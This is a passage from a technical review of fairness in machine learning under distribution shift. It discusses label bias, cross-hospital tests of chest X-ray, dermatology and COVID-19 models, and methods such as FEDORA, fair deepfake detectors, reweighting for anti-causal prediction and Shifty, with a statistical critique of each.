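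If a lender or hospital knows that its labels are sound and that the differences in prevalence are real, the results favour the class-conditional method, subject to the caveat about the appendix. If the labels themselves are biased, neither study offers a dependable remedy.

### What planted bias leaves out

The researchers randomly selected which cases to delete or relabel, but real errors follow a pattern. Doctors are more likely to miss mild disease than severe disease. If they miss mild disease more often in one group, that group will have fewer recorded cases, and those cases will be more severe on average. The annotation disparity therefore also creates a presentation disparity, which changes P(X | Y, A), so the guarantee for class-conditional invariance under prevalence shift no longer applies. *No Fair Lunch* notes that real datasets may contain several fair and unfair disparities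 at once, and its authors knew of no image-analysis method that could handle both kinds together.

Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, study segmentation, where labelling errors follow a visible pattern. An annotator outlines an object such as a tumour. Mistakes cluster along the edge, and an annotator who finds an image hard to read tends to draw every outline too tight or too loose. Flipping labels at random would not reproduce this pattern.

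Their four datasets range from full control over the bias to none. In photographs of faces, they shrank the outlines for a chosen share of women. For microscope images of cells, they used two real annotation styles and assigned the looser one to images they had tinted. For photographs of skin lesions with several annotations each, they used the looser annotators' outlines for darker-skinned patients. The fourth dataset, ordinary lesion images with a single outline each and no planted bias, is the most realistic, but it cannot show whether a gap between skin tones comes from labelling errors or from something else.

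The unaltered data are also a weak reference point. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge that some of their datasets probably contained underdiagnosis before they injected more, though they expect it to have a smaller effect than the injected bias. An encoder that corrected the original bias would lose accuracy on test labels that still contain it.

A proper test needs biased training data and an unbiased test set from the same setting. Jones and colleagues observe that a hospital with such a test set could train on it and would not need a fair encoder.

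## Results across real hospitals, places and years

*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* is a systematic review of AI models tested in new clinical settings. It reports that specificity, the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears, fell by up to 24% at outside sites. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients a model detects, stayed above 85% in most external tests.

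Results for all patients combined do not show whether performance fell more for one group than for another. The studies below report results by group, but most of their evidence comes from ordinary models or from simple adjustments to finished predictions, and none of them tested a disentangled encoder. Two of the studies, one on chest X-rays and one on COVID-19 screening, also tested adversarially trained models at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

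### Skin photographs from four countries

In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary network on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two American states. The network used photographs, age and sex to classify each case as one of 26 common skin conditions or "other". The researchers counted a case as correct if the recorded condition was among the network's top three predictions. They then tested the network on cases from Colombia and from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand.

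| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The widest gap between age groups was about 1 point in the American test set, 13 in Colombia and 21 in Australia and New Zealand, so the network would have seemed fair if tested only on the American set.

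The error margins published with these figures measure only the variation across ten training runs, so they leave out the uncertainty from having so few patients. Colombia contributed 314 patients aged 18–29 and 226 aged 65 or over, which gives the 13-point gap a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 20 points. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

### Testing which distributions moved

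Schrouff and colleagues designed a test to find out what had changed between sites. It starts from a diagram of causes. In the skin example, age and sex influence which condition a person has, and all three influence the photograph. The test then takes each variable U in turn and asks whether it still differs between sites among people who are alike in the causes of U:

P(U | causes of U, old site) = P(U | causes of U, new site)

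The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to guess a patient's site from the causes of U.
2. Use its guesses to give more weight to patients who are unusual for their site, until the causes are distributed alike at both.
3. Compare the weighted averages of U with a t-test, and repeat on many random resamples.

Suppose a condition affects 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones at both sites, but older patients make up 20% of the first site and 50% of the second. The raw prevalences are then 7% and 10%. If the two age groups are weighted equally, the prevalence is 10% at both sites, so the raw difference comes entirely from age. Images have too many pixels to compare one by one, so the test compares the outputs of a disease classifier instead.

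In Colombia, all three parts of the distribution had shifted. The patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Three of the 27 categories differed in frequency even after weighting for age and sex. The images also differed among patients with the same condition, age and sex. For example, the median number of photographs per case for older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a benign growth, was three in the American data and five in Colombia, although Colombia had only 18 such cases. In Australia and New Zealand, 25 of the 27 categories had changed in frequency.

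The guarantee for equalized odds under prevalence shift does not apply here, because it requires P(X | Y, A) to stay fixed and these findings show that it did not. Reweighting the conditions would probably not have been enough, because the network's accuracy on seborrhoeic keratosis rose with age in Colombia but not in the United States.

The test is better at finding changes than at ruling them out. It compares only averages, so it can miss a change in spread, and it has little power in small samples. When Schrouff and colleagues compared random parts of the American data with each other, the test raised a false alarm 2% to 8.5% of the time, close to the intended 5%. Its conclusions also depend on a causal diagram that the researchers have to assume.

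Adding training data from more countries did not close the gap between age groups. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network on the American cases and those from Australia and New Zealand, then tested it in Colombia. When only the network's first choice counted, the gap there was 11.4 points, compared with 11.5 for the network trained on the American cases alone.

### A correction that failed in the next ward

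Fairness can fail to transfer even within one hospital. Schrouff and colleagues used records from a Boston hospital to predict which intensive care patients would stay more than three days. They trained the model on 80% of the 17,641 patients from general units and used the rest for tuning and testing. They also tested it on 10,442 patients from cardiac units. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 78.6% in the general units to 79.7% in the cardiac units, so it would not have revealed that the accuracy gap between men and women grew from about 1 percentage point to 2.7.

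The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both the general and cardiac units, but different age groups had the worse results. Patients aged 45 to 64 had relatively poor results in the general units and relatively good ones in the cardiac units. The cardiac patients were older, more of them were men (65%, compared with 50% in the general units), and their earlier illnesses and treatments differed. Many of these differences were probably due to the reason for admission, which the model did not receive.

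Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates between age groups in the general units. In those units, the equalized odds gap, averaged over the two labels, fell almost to zero, and the accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same adjustment raised the equalized odds gap from 0.05 to 0.16 and the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. A similar adjustment for demographic parity also worked only in the general units.

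The result shows that a correction fitted to one population can do harm in another, even when both are in the same building. It is not direct evidence about fair encoders, because these corrections change the final predictions.

### American states and survey years

Outside medicine, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, built prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, with data for every state from 2014 to 2018. Their main task was to predict whether a worker earned more than $50,000, and they measured the demographic parity gap between white and Black workers. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in the other 49, accuracy and the parity gap could each rise or fall. Adjusting a model to satisfy parity in the state where it was trained did not prevent gaps in other states.

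They tested only one fair representation, the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, and did not include it in the state-to-state comparison. They did compare applying it once to the whole country with applying it separately in each state. The second approach gives each state its own encoder, so no encoder has to transfer to another state. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then the parity gap in percentage points.

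| Method | One national model | A model for each state |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.7%, 17.7 | 82.8%, 16.9 |
| Zemel and colleagues' prototypes | 78.7%, 16.6 | 79.4%, 14.0 |
| Separate cut-offs for each race | 79.2%, 0.3 | 80.2%, −0.6 |

Separate encoders gave better results than a national one on both measures, but in both cases the prototypes narrowed the gap too little to justify the lost accuracy. Nationally, they lowered accuracy by 3 points and narrowed the gap by about 1 point, while separate cut-offs closed the gap and lowered accuracy less. However, the cut-offs require the person's race at the time of the decision, and a data owner who releases Z cannot make a vendor use them. The prototypes' effect also varied by place, cutting the parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others.

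Testing models on later years worsened results less than testing them in different places. Ding and colleagues trained national models on the 2014 data and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, but the parity gap barely changed, with or without a fairness method. This was also true of the prototypes.

This is probably because a fixed model's parity gap depends only on its inputs. If jobs, ages and education change little in four years while wages rise past a fixed $50,000 threshold, more predictions become wrong but the approval rates stay the same. This doesn't explain why the gap in true positive rates also stayed roughly constant, since that gap depends on the labels.

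The national figures may also hide changes within states, because the average can stay the same if the parity gap widens in some states and narrows in others. Chen and colleagues trained a separate income classifier for each state on the 2014 data and applied it to the 2018 data. In some states, accuracy fell and the parity gap widened.

### Adversarial training on six X-ray collections

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the most extensive test of adversarial encoders in new hospitals, reported in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They used six chest X-ray datasets whose patients and label frequencies differ greatly.

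| Collection | Images | Aged 80–100 | No finding | Fluid around the lungs | Collapsed lung | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC (Boston) | 357,167 | 15.1% | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 222,792 | 16.0% | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH (Bethesda) | 112,120 | 0.9% | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
| SIIM (Bethesda) | 11,582 | 0.9% | – | – | 28.4% | – |
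| PadChest (Alicante) | 144,478 | 22.6% | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr (Hanoi) | 6,354 | 5.1% | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

The sensitive attributes were age, sex, race, and sex combined with race. For each one, the researchers compared two groups, such as patients aged 18–40 and 80–100, or white men and Black women. They measured the error most likely to delay treatment. This is the false positive rate for "no finding" (the share of sick patients whom the model labels as healthy) and the false negative rate for the three diseases.

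They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston images with six methods:

- ordinary training
- resampling, to balance the groups
- GroupDRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss
- DANN, the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues, with patient groups in place of domains
- CDANN, a version of DANN that also takes the disease label into account
- a moving average of the network's weights, meant to improve results on new images in general

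In Boston, ordinary networks missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in the other. The fairness methods DANN and GroupDRO could close that gap with a similar AUC. The fairer models did worse in other ways, as expected from the conflict between equalized odds and calibration. When predicting "no finding", models with smaller fairness gaps had larger differences in calibration between groups and lower precision.

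For the main external test, Yang, Zhang and colleagues pooled the other five collections. Networks that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere much less reliably. For each of 16 combinations of task and attribute, they calculated the correlation across networks between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap outside. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. The correlation was negative in five cases, meaning that networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

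Pooling the collections may explain part of this. According to the published figures, Stanford and Alicante supply about 98% of the external images of patients aged 80–100, while the NIH collection supplies 39% of those aged 18–40. If a network does worse on all NIH images, regardless of the patient's age, the pooled results will show a gap between old and young patients.

A simple sum shows how a gap opens in a new hospital:

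gap in the new hospital = gap at home + change for group 1 − change for group 2

One ordinary network trained at Stanford misclassified sick men and sick women as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of about 3 points. Making the network fairer at Stanford could not have prevented this, because there was almost no gap to remove.

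### Choosing a model before seeing the next hospital

A developer usually has to choose a model without data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested eight selection rules that use only the Boston data. They limited the choice to networks whose AUC was within 5% of the best ordinary network's. For 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute, they compared each rule's choice with the network that was fairest at the new site.

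Two rules for choosing a network led to smaller average fairness gaps at new sites than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. Both selected the network whose features made the patient's group hardest for a probe to predict. Among the fairest networks from each training method, DANN's had the smallest average gap at the new sites.

This is the strongest evidence that adversarial training can help fairness survive a move between real hospitals, but the published p-values make it look stronger than it is. The p-value for the better of the two rules against the smallest-gap rule is about 10⁻⁹³. A rank test on 42 results for each rule could not give a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴, so the test must have compared averages from the study's 1,000 random resamples. Drawing more resamples would lower the p-value further without adding any patients. If the test used 1,000 averages for each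 rule, its p-value implies a modest advantage, with the better rule having the smaller average in about 77% of random pairings. The corresponding figure for DANN against ordinary training is about 80%, which is also modest.

The 42 combinations are also far from independent, since many share the same images. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so all the external evidence on race comes from one hospital. Some groups are also very small. For example, the Hanoi collection has about 44 images of a collapsed lung, and only two of them would show patients over 80 if the condition is equally common at every age.

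Theory favours class-conditional invariance when only prevalence shifts, so DANN's advantage over CDANN is unexpected. However, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the collections in images as well as labels, for most groups and sites. When they rebalanced a test set so that every group had the same prevalence, some fairness gaps narrowed, but large gaps remained.

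### Whether a trace of the group is harmful

The success of the probe-based rules seems to support the idea that group information in a representation causes unfairness. Among the networks trained in Boston, those whose features contained more group information tended to have wider fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, 0.71 for fluid around the lungs and race, and 0.59 for collapsed lung and sex.

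Parikh and colleagues call this intuition a misunderstanding, because signs of disease alone can reveal a patient's group when the disease is more common in some groups than in others. Yang, Zhang and colleagues accept that a network can encode a patient's group without using it in its predictions. They think a model should rely on sex or age to the extent that it truly affects the risk of a disease, as sex does for breast cancer.

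The two positions are compatible. The correlations are across networks trained for the same task on the same images, so the link between disease and age is the same for all of them. If age is easier to predict from one network's representation than from that of an equally accurate network, the first is probably retaining information that the diagnosis doesn't need. A probe can therefore help rank networks, even though removing all information about age would also remove signs of disease.

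The correlations do not establish that the extra information causes the gaps, because the networks had different training settings and one setting could affect both. The probe was a logistic regression, so it may have missed information encoded nonlinearly. DANN's results are better evidence of a cause because it deliberately suppresses group information, but an adversary also changes other things about a network.

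### COVID-19 screening in four English hospital groups

Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), in *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, trained a network to detect COVID-19 in emergency patients from blood tests and vital signs. The training data came from Oxford's hospitals and covered 701 patients who tested positive in the first wave and 114,957 patients from before the pandemic. The sensitive attribute was ethnicity, and the adversary received the network's prediction and the true label, as in the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell. The study therefore tests adversarial training for a finished model, not for producing a representation that a data owner could safely release.

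They tested the network on later patients in Oxford and at three other NHS trusts, which run English public hospitals. To measure fairness, they calculated the standard deviation of the true positive rate across ethnic groups, then did the same for the false positive rate. If both spreads were zero, the network would satisfy equalized odds. In the table, the sensitivity range covers the ordinary and the adversarial network. The spreads are in percentage points, with the ordinary network first.

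| Trust | Patients | COVID-19 positive | Sensitivity | Spread in true positive rates | Spread in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22,857 | 8.8% | 84.4–86.0% | 3.87, 2.24 | 5.74, 5.39 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 5.3% | 85.7–86.1% | 4.90, 4.80 | 3.61, 3.61 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 4.3% | 84.7–86.8% | 9.85, 9.75 | 5.10, 3.87 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 12.2% | 84.7–85.4% | 9.64, 9.54 | 10.39, 9.70 |

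Yang, Soltan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training demonstrably improved fairness with little or no loss of performance. True positive rates support the fairness claim only in Oxford, where their spread fell by 42%, compared with 0.1 points at each of the other three trusts. False positive rates became clearly more equal in Birmingham, slightly more equal in Bedfordshire and Oxford, and no more equal in Portsmouth.

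The study gives no confidence intervals for the spreads, and some of the groups are too small to support any conclusion. Bedfordshire had 36 Black patients. If they had COVID-19 at the trust's average rate, about four were positive, and one more or one fewer detection would change the group's true positive rate by 25 percentage points. Of the 144 positive patients there across all ethnic groups, one network detected one more than the other.

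A cut-off chosen in one place also performed differently elsewhere. The researchers set it to detect 90% of cases, but sensitivity was between 84% and 87% at every trust. Specificity ranged from 63% in Portsmouth to 82% in Bedfordshire, so a healthy patient in Portsmouth was about twice as likely to get a false alarm as one in Bedfordshire.

In a second experiment, the sensitive attribute was the hospital trust. The adversary reduced the spread between trusts from 2.0 to 1.7 points for true positive rates and from 5.3 to 4.8 points for false positive rates. But all four trusts had contributed training data, so these results are little evidence of how the method would perform at a new trust.

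### Labels that change with the place

A fairness gap measured in a new hospital depends on that hospital's labels, which may not mean the same thing as the training labels. In Schrouff and colleagues' study, several clinicians supplied the American skin diagnoses, while biopsies confirmed some of those from Australia and New Zealand. In the COVID-19 study, the patients labelled uninfected in training were certain to be so because they came to hospital before the pandemic. Later patients' labels came from a test that detects only about 80–90% of infections.

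Such differences can create a gap even if the model works equally well for everyone. Suppose a model flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones in both groups. If group 2's records are accurate but one in five patients recorded as sick in group 1 is actually healthy, the measured true positive rate for group 1 is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 76%. The hospital would report a 14-point gap caused entirely by errors in its records.

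Even the same definition can mean different things in different years. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, the year of the Adult data, and at the 89th percentile among women. In Ding and colleagues' 2018 data, about 37% of workers earned more than that. When they varied the threshold between $6,000 and about $70,000 in the 1994 data, the size of the fairness gaps and the accuracy lost in closing them varied substantially.

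### From stored records to patients

Both adversarial studies used stored records, and neither reports a hospital relying on an adversarially trained model to treat patients. An earlier COVID-19 screening tool for the same task was deployed in a pilot, but it used XGBoost without an adversary.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration does not require developers to validate clinical AI models at outside hospitals. They recommend that hospitals continuously monitor a model's results, both overall and for each group. For small groups, collecting enough data can take many years. To estimate a true positive rate of about 85% to within 5 points, a hospital needs roughly 200 infected patients from the group. Bedfordshire's three months of records probably include about four infected Black patients, so at that rate Bedfordshire would need 11 years to collect enough.

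## Encoders designed to stay fair after a shift

Most of the encoders described so far are trained on a single population, and their training does not account for a shift to another. Researchers have proposed several remedies, which differ in what the encoder's owner must know about the new population.

| What the owner must know | Remedy | Assumption most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the new population, but several labelled training domains | Generate synthetic domains and train a classifier to be fair on them too | Content, style and sensitive attribute vary independently |
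| Nothing about the new population, but which correlation in the training data is misleading | Reweight the data to remove the correlation, then enforce invariance | The label and the attribute affect the input separately |
| The new group proportions, or a range for them | Test the model against those proportions and withhold it if it fails | People within each group stay the same |
| The new prevalence in each group | Move each group's cut-off | Positive and negative cases in each group look as they did before |
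| Unlabelled records from the new population | Reweight the training records to resemble them | A given record keeps the same chance of a positive label |

Most methods need some information about the new population. *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lists 20 earlier studies, 12 of which required some access to that population.

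### Synthetic domains from three codes

Zhao and colleagues' method, FEDORA, uses a disentangled encoder to generate new domains. A domain here is a source of data with its own visual style and its own correlation between the label and the sensitive attribute. In their example, most men are not cooking in a set of kitchen photographs but are cooking in a set of kitchen paintings.

Three encoders turn each image into a content code c, a style code s and a sensitive code a. A decoder rebuilds the image from all three. Training combines three main losses:

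- The image loss is the error in rebuilding an image from its own codes.
- The code loss checks the reverse direction. The decoder makes an image from codes that include random ones, and the encoders must recover those codes from the image.
- The sensitive loss is the error of a small classifier that predicts the sensitive attribute A from a.

None of these losses directly penalises information about A in c, as FFVAE's total correlation term would.

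The second stage trains a classifier f. For each training image x with label y, it does the following:

1. Keep the content code c, and replace the other two codes with random draws a′ and s′.
2. Decode the three codes into a synthetic image x′, which keeps the label y and gets the sensitive attribute that the small classifier predicts from a′.
3. Adjust f to reduce L_cls + λ₁·L_inv + λ₂·L_fair.

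L_cls is the prediction loss on the original images. L_inv measures how much the predictions for x and x′ differ. L_fair adds the demographic parity gap among the original images to the gap among the synthetic ones. The weights adjust themselves during training:

λ₂ ← max(λ₂ + η(L_fair − γ), 0)

The fairness weight rises when the gap exceeds a tolerance γ (0.025 in the experiments) and falls when the gap is smaller. λ₁ follows the same rule.

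With coloured digits, for instance, the digit is the content, its colour is the style and the background colour is the sensitive attribute. FEDORA might turn a red 7 on one background into a green 7 on another. Since the new background is random, it is uncorrelated with the label in the synthetic images. The final classifier takes the image as input, not the codes, so FEDORA suits an organisation that controls the final model but not one that wants to release a representation.

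The two constraints conflict if both must hold exactly. Predictions that never change with a or s can depend only on c. If c contains no group information beyond what the label implies, those predictions satisfy equalized odds. In a domain where the label's prevalence differs between groups, they can then satisfy demographic parity only if they are independent of the label. FEDORA avoids this outcome by allowing some violation of both constraints.

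Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on unfairness in an unseen domain:

new gap ≤ average training gap + √2·(distance to the nearest training domain) + √2·(largest distance between training domains)

The limit uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions that do not overlap. The distributions of red, green and blue digits do not overlap, so each distance term is about 1.18. A parity gap cannot exceed 1, so in that case the limit does not rule out any possible gap.

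### FEDORA on held-out domains

Zhao and colleagues held out each domain in turn and trained on the rest. They used four datasets:

- **Coloured digits:** the domains are digit colours, and the label is whether the digit is 5 or above.
- **FairFace:** the domains are seven racial groups, the sensitive attribute is gender, and the label is whether a person is at least 50.
- **Dated photographs:** the domains are three periods, the sensitive attribute is whether the location is in North America, and the label is indoors or outdoors.
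- **New York police stops:** the domains are the five boroughs in 2011, the sensitive attribute is whether the person is Black, and the label is whether they had a weapon.

The table gives the parity ratio and then accuracy, averaged over the held-out domains. The ratio is the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates. DANN, the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues, is listed here among the methods for coping with new domains. FATDM is an earlier method for staying both fair and accurate in new domains.

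| Data | Ordinary training | DANN | FATDM | FEDORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.48, 97.2% | 0.36, 85.0% | 0.66, 95.6% | 0.71, 96.8% |
| FairFace | 0.51, 93.1% | 0.47, 90.1% | 0.67, 92.5% | 0.70, 93.4% |
| Dated photographs | 0.80, 68.8% | 0.75, 63.7% | 0.84, 80.2% | 0.92, 83.1% |
| Police stops | 0.90, 59.1% | 0.90, 55.4% | 0.87, 59.7% | 0.97, 60.0% |

FEDORA had the highest average ratio of all 20 methods on image data and on the police records, but some of its individual results were poor. On FairFace, its ratio was 0.98 for Southeast Asian faces but only 0.48 for Indian faces, slightly below the 0.50 from ordinary training. The ratio was below 0.6 in four of the seven racial groups, well short of the 0.8 threshold in the American 80 percent rule.

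One result on the digits is also hard to explain. Among green digits, the published figures imply that the positive label is only 0.43 times as common on one background as on the other. For FEDORA's predictions on these digits, the reported ratio is 0.98, with 97.9% accuracy. Raising the ratio from 0.43 to 0.98 requires many wrong predictions. If about half of the digits are 5 or above, the reported ratio and accuracy can both be right only if one background appears in fewer than about 8% of the images.

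In an ablation of the method from the FairFace experiment, the ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.58 without synthetic images, to 0.49 without a separate sensitive code and to 0.42 without the fairness term. Disentanglement therefore seems to help, but only together with an explicit fairness constraint.

The shift in digit colours is constructed, while the other datasets contain real differences, although FairFace's racial groups are parts of one collection rather than separate places. The boroughs come closest to a data owner's situation, but the ratio there was already 0.90 under ordinary training. The selected number of training steps ranged from 500 to 8,000 depending on the held-out borough, so a good result in a new place may depend on careful tuning.

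Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FEDORA may fail if the data have more than three factors, if the factors are correlated, or if the domains do not share the same content. Correlation is the most likely problem, because the method is meant for data whose label and sensitive attribute are correlated. Changing a person's apparent gender while preserving every sign of age is much harder than changing the background of a digit without altering the digit, and an error would give the synthetic image the wrong label.

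### Deepfake detection across datasets

A deepfake is an image or video that a neural network has generated or altered, often to show a person doing something they never did. Deepfake detectors can make more mistakes for some racial groups and genders than for others. In *Preserving Fairness Generalization in Deepfake Detection* by Lin, He and colleagues (2024), the encoder separates background content, demographic features and signs of forgery. It also separates signs specific to one forgery technique from signs common to several.

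Unlike FFVAE, this design keeps the demographic code. Forgery usually alters the face, so removing demographic features could also remove evidence of forgery. The detector standardises the common forgery features, then rescales and shifts them using the mean and spread of the demographic features. A fairness loss gives extra weight to the groups with the highest losses, and to the hardest images within each group. Training also favours network weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss, which Lin and colleagues call flattening the loss landscape.

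They trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on three other collections. The table gives a score for how much false positive rates differ across combinations of race and gender (lower is fairer), followed by the AUC. DAW-FDD is an earlier detector with a fairness loss.

| Test data | Ordinary detector | DAW-FDD | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ | 31.3, 92.8% | 14.1, 97.5% | 10.6, 98.3% |
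| DFDC | 52.8, 56.7% | 45.1, 60.0% | 40.7, 61.5% |
| Celeb-DF | 27.6, 62.7% | 22.3, 69.6% | 10.6, 74.4% |
| DFD | 35.1, 74.3% | 34.0, 71.4% | 26.1, 84.8% |

By this measure, the new detector was the fairest of the three on every collection, but its fairness held up less well than its lead over the other two. Its unfairness score was almost four times as high on DFDC as on the training collection, and its AUC on DFDC was not far above 50%, the level of random guessing. On Celeb-DF, DAW-FDD had a smaller demographic parity gap than the new detector.

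Much of the gain came from the optimiser. Removing its flattening step raised the unfairness score on Celeb-DF from 10.6 to 18.6, while removing the step that combines demographic and forgery features raised it to 14.7. The published comparison has no error bars, so small differences may reflect variation between training runs.

These are real shifts between collections, which contain different people and forgery techniques. The weakest assumption is that features common to the known techniques will also appear in new ones. Lin and colleagues list as a limitation that their method needs training data from several techniques, and they leave images from newer generators to future work.

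Two later papers introduce different methods rather than replicating the 2024 detector. *Data-Driven Fairness Generalization for Deepfake Detection* (2024) attributes some of the remaining bias to unequal group sizes in the training data and balances the groups with synthetic examples. *Fair Deepfake Detectors Can Generalize* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also reweights the data, but suppresses demographic signals instead of feeding them to the detector. It reports better fairness and accuracy than several leading detectors on three cross-domain benchmarks. If that result holds up, a detector can be fair on new collections without combining demographic and forgery features.

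### Reweighting to an uncorrelated population

In *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, Makar and D'Amour (2022) identify a causal structure under which fairness and robustness require the same thing. Their example is detecting pneumonia (Y) in chest X-rays (X), with sex as the sensitive attribute (A). They assume that pneumonia and sex both affect the image and that neither causes the other, though the two may be correlated in the data. They also assume that pneumonia affects the image only through certain features, X*, which a function of the image can recover.

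The populations they consider differ only in P(A | Y), the mix of men and women among sick and healthy patients. If e_ay is a model's error rate for group a and label y, its overall error in population t is

error_t = Σ over y of P(Y = y) × [P_t(A = 0 | Y = y)·e_0y + P_t(A = 1 | Y = y)·e_1y]

Under equalized odds, e_0y equals e_1y, so changing the mix of men and women has no effect on the total. Makar and D'Amour call this property risk invariance and prove it for predicted probabilities as well as decisions.

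Suppose 90% of patients with pneumonia are women and 90% of healthy patients are men. A model that uses sex as a shortcut might misclassify 5% of sick women and healthy men but 40% of sick men and healthy women, for an overall error rate of 8.5%. If the correlation reverses, so that 90% of the sick are men and 90% of the healthy are women, its error rate rises to 36.5%. A model with a 15% error rate in all four groups does worse before the shift, but its error rate stays at 15% afterward.

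Makar and D'Amour also prove that the most accurate risk-invariant model predicts P(Y = 1 | X*), and that this model satisfies equalized odds. Equalized odds therefore doesn't conflict with the best performance that holds under the shift, although accuracy in the training population may be lower. The model violates demographic parity whenever pneumonia and sex are correlated.

To approach the ideal model, they give each training record the weight

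u(y, a) = P(Y = y)·P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

which makes the label and the attribute uncorrelated in the weighted data. They then train with an MMD penalty on the difference between men's and women's representations. Because the weighted groups have equal prevalence, marginal invariance no longer forces the encoder to discard signs of pneumonia.

In the example above, each sick man gets a weight of 6.6 and each sick woman 0.38, so one sick man counts as much as 17 sick women. Such uneven weights make estimates noisy. A weighted average here is about as precise as an unweighted average from 40% as many records. If the training data contained no sick men, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

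Makar and D'Amour tested the method on 21,232 CheXpert studies, resampled to create this training mix. They compared it with ordinary training and with unweighted MMD penalties for marginal and class-conditional invariance. They varied the share of women among the sick, and of men among the healthy, from 10% to 95% across six test sets.

The ordinary network had the highest AUC on the training mix, but its AUC fell quickly as the correlation weakened or reversed. The marginal penalty produced the opposite dependence on sex. The weighted method performed worse than ordinary training on the training mix but performed best on the populations that differed most from it. Models with smaller equalized odds violations also had more stable losses, as the theory predicts.

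The class-conditional penalty should also have worked, but it was less fair and less stable than the weighted one. It compares men and women separately among the sick and the healthy, and a batch of 64 images from this training mix contains about two sick men on average. Makar and D'Amour suggest comparing the penalty's values on training and validation data, and preferring the weighted method if they differ greatly. Their error estimates come from resampling the test images, so they don't include variation between training runs.

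The shift was constructed by resampling, which kept P(X | Y, A) fixed. The assumption most likely to fail elsewhere is that the disease and the attribute affect the input separately. Makar and D'Amour give heart conditions as a counterexample, because they look very different on a child's electrocardiogram than on an adult's. The result also depends on the direction of causation. If the inputs cause the label, as environmental risks cause heart disease, demographic parity can be compatible with a related kind of robustness.

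### Guarantees for a new group mix

An owner can also leave the encoder unchanged and test whether the finished model will remain fair. Giguere and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2022, for cases where only the proportions of demographic groups change. As Barrainkua and colleagues describe it, the owner supplies the new proportions or a range for each. Like FRG, the method trains on one part of the data, tests on the other and returns no model if the test fails. Unlike FRG's, its high-confidence limit on unfairness applies to the new population.

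As shown earlier, changing only the proportions of the protected groups does not affect the parity gap, so the test matters when the proportions of other groups change. Suppose a lender measures the gap between men and women while the age mix of its applicants changes. It approves 70% of younger people of either sex, 50% of older women and 60% of older men. If half of each sex is older, the approval rates are 60% for women and 65% for men. If four-fifths of each sex is older, the rates fall to 54% and 62%, and the gap grows from 5 to 8 points.

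With 1,000 held-out people in each of the four combinations of sex and age, the 95% upper confidence limit on that 8-point gap is about 11 points. The model would pass if the lender accepts a gap of up to 12 points, but not if it accepts only up to 10.

This algorithm, called Shifty, can often return no model. Taturyan and colleagues compared it with their own method on Adult and COMPAS under simulated demographic shift. For some fairness limits, it found no solution in up to 5 of 10 runs, and the comparison excluded those runs from Shifty's scores. Anyone using Shifty would also have to plan for getting no model.

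The guarantee assumes that the people within each group stay the same. If older applicants in the new region have lower incomes than those in the training data, the limit may be wrong even if the forecast of the age mix is exact.

### Unlabelled records and new cut-offs

Unlabelled records can reveal changes that do not appear in group proportions. Chen and colleagues describe three methods that use such records under covariate shift. One relies on a causal diagram of the expected shift, another optimises for the worst plausible case, and a third works even if the classifier cannot use group membership. All three assume that P(Y | X, A) stays fixed. If the same symptoms come to indicate a different risk of disease, researchers cannot detect the change from unlabelled records alone.

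Asiaee and Aryan instead adjust cut-offs to the new prevalences. An owner can forecast each cut-off's approval rate from those prevalences, as shown earlier, and choose cut-offs that make the groups' rates equal. Unlabelled records can supply the prevalence if nobody knows it:

new prevalence = (new approval rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

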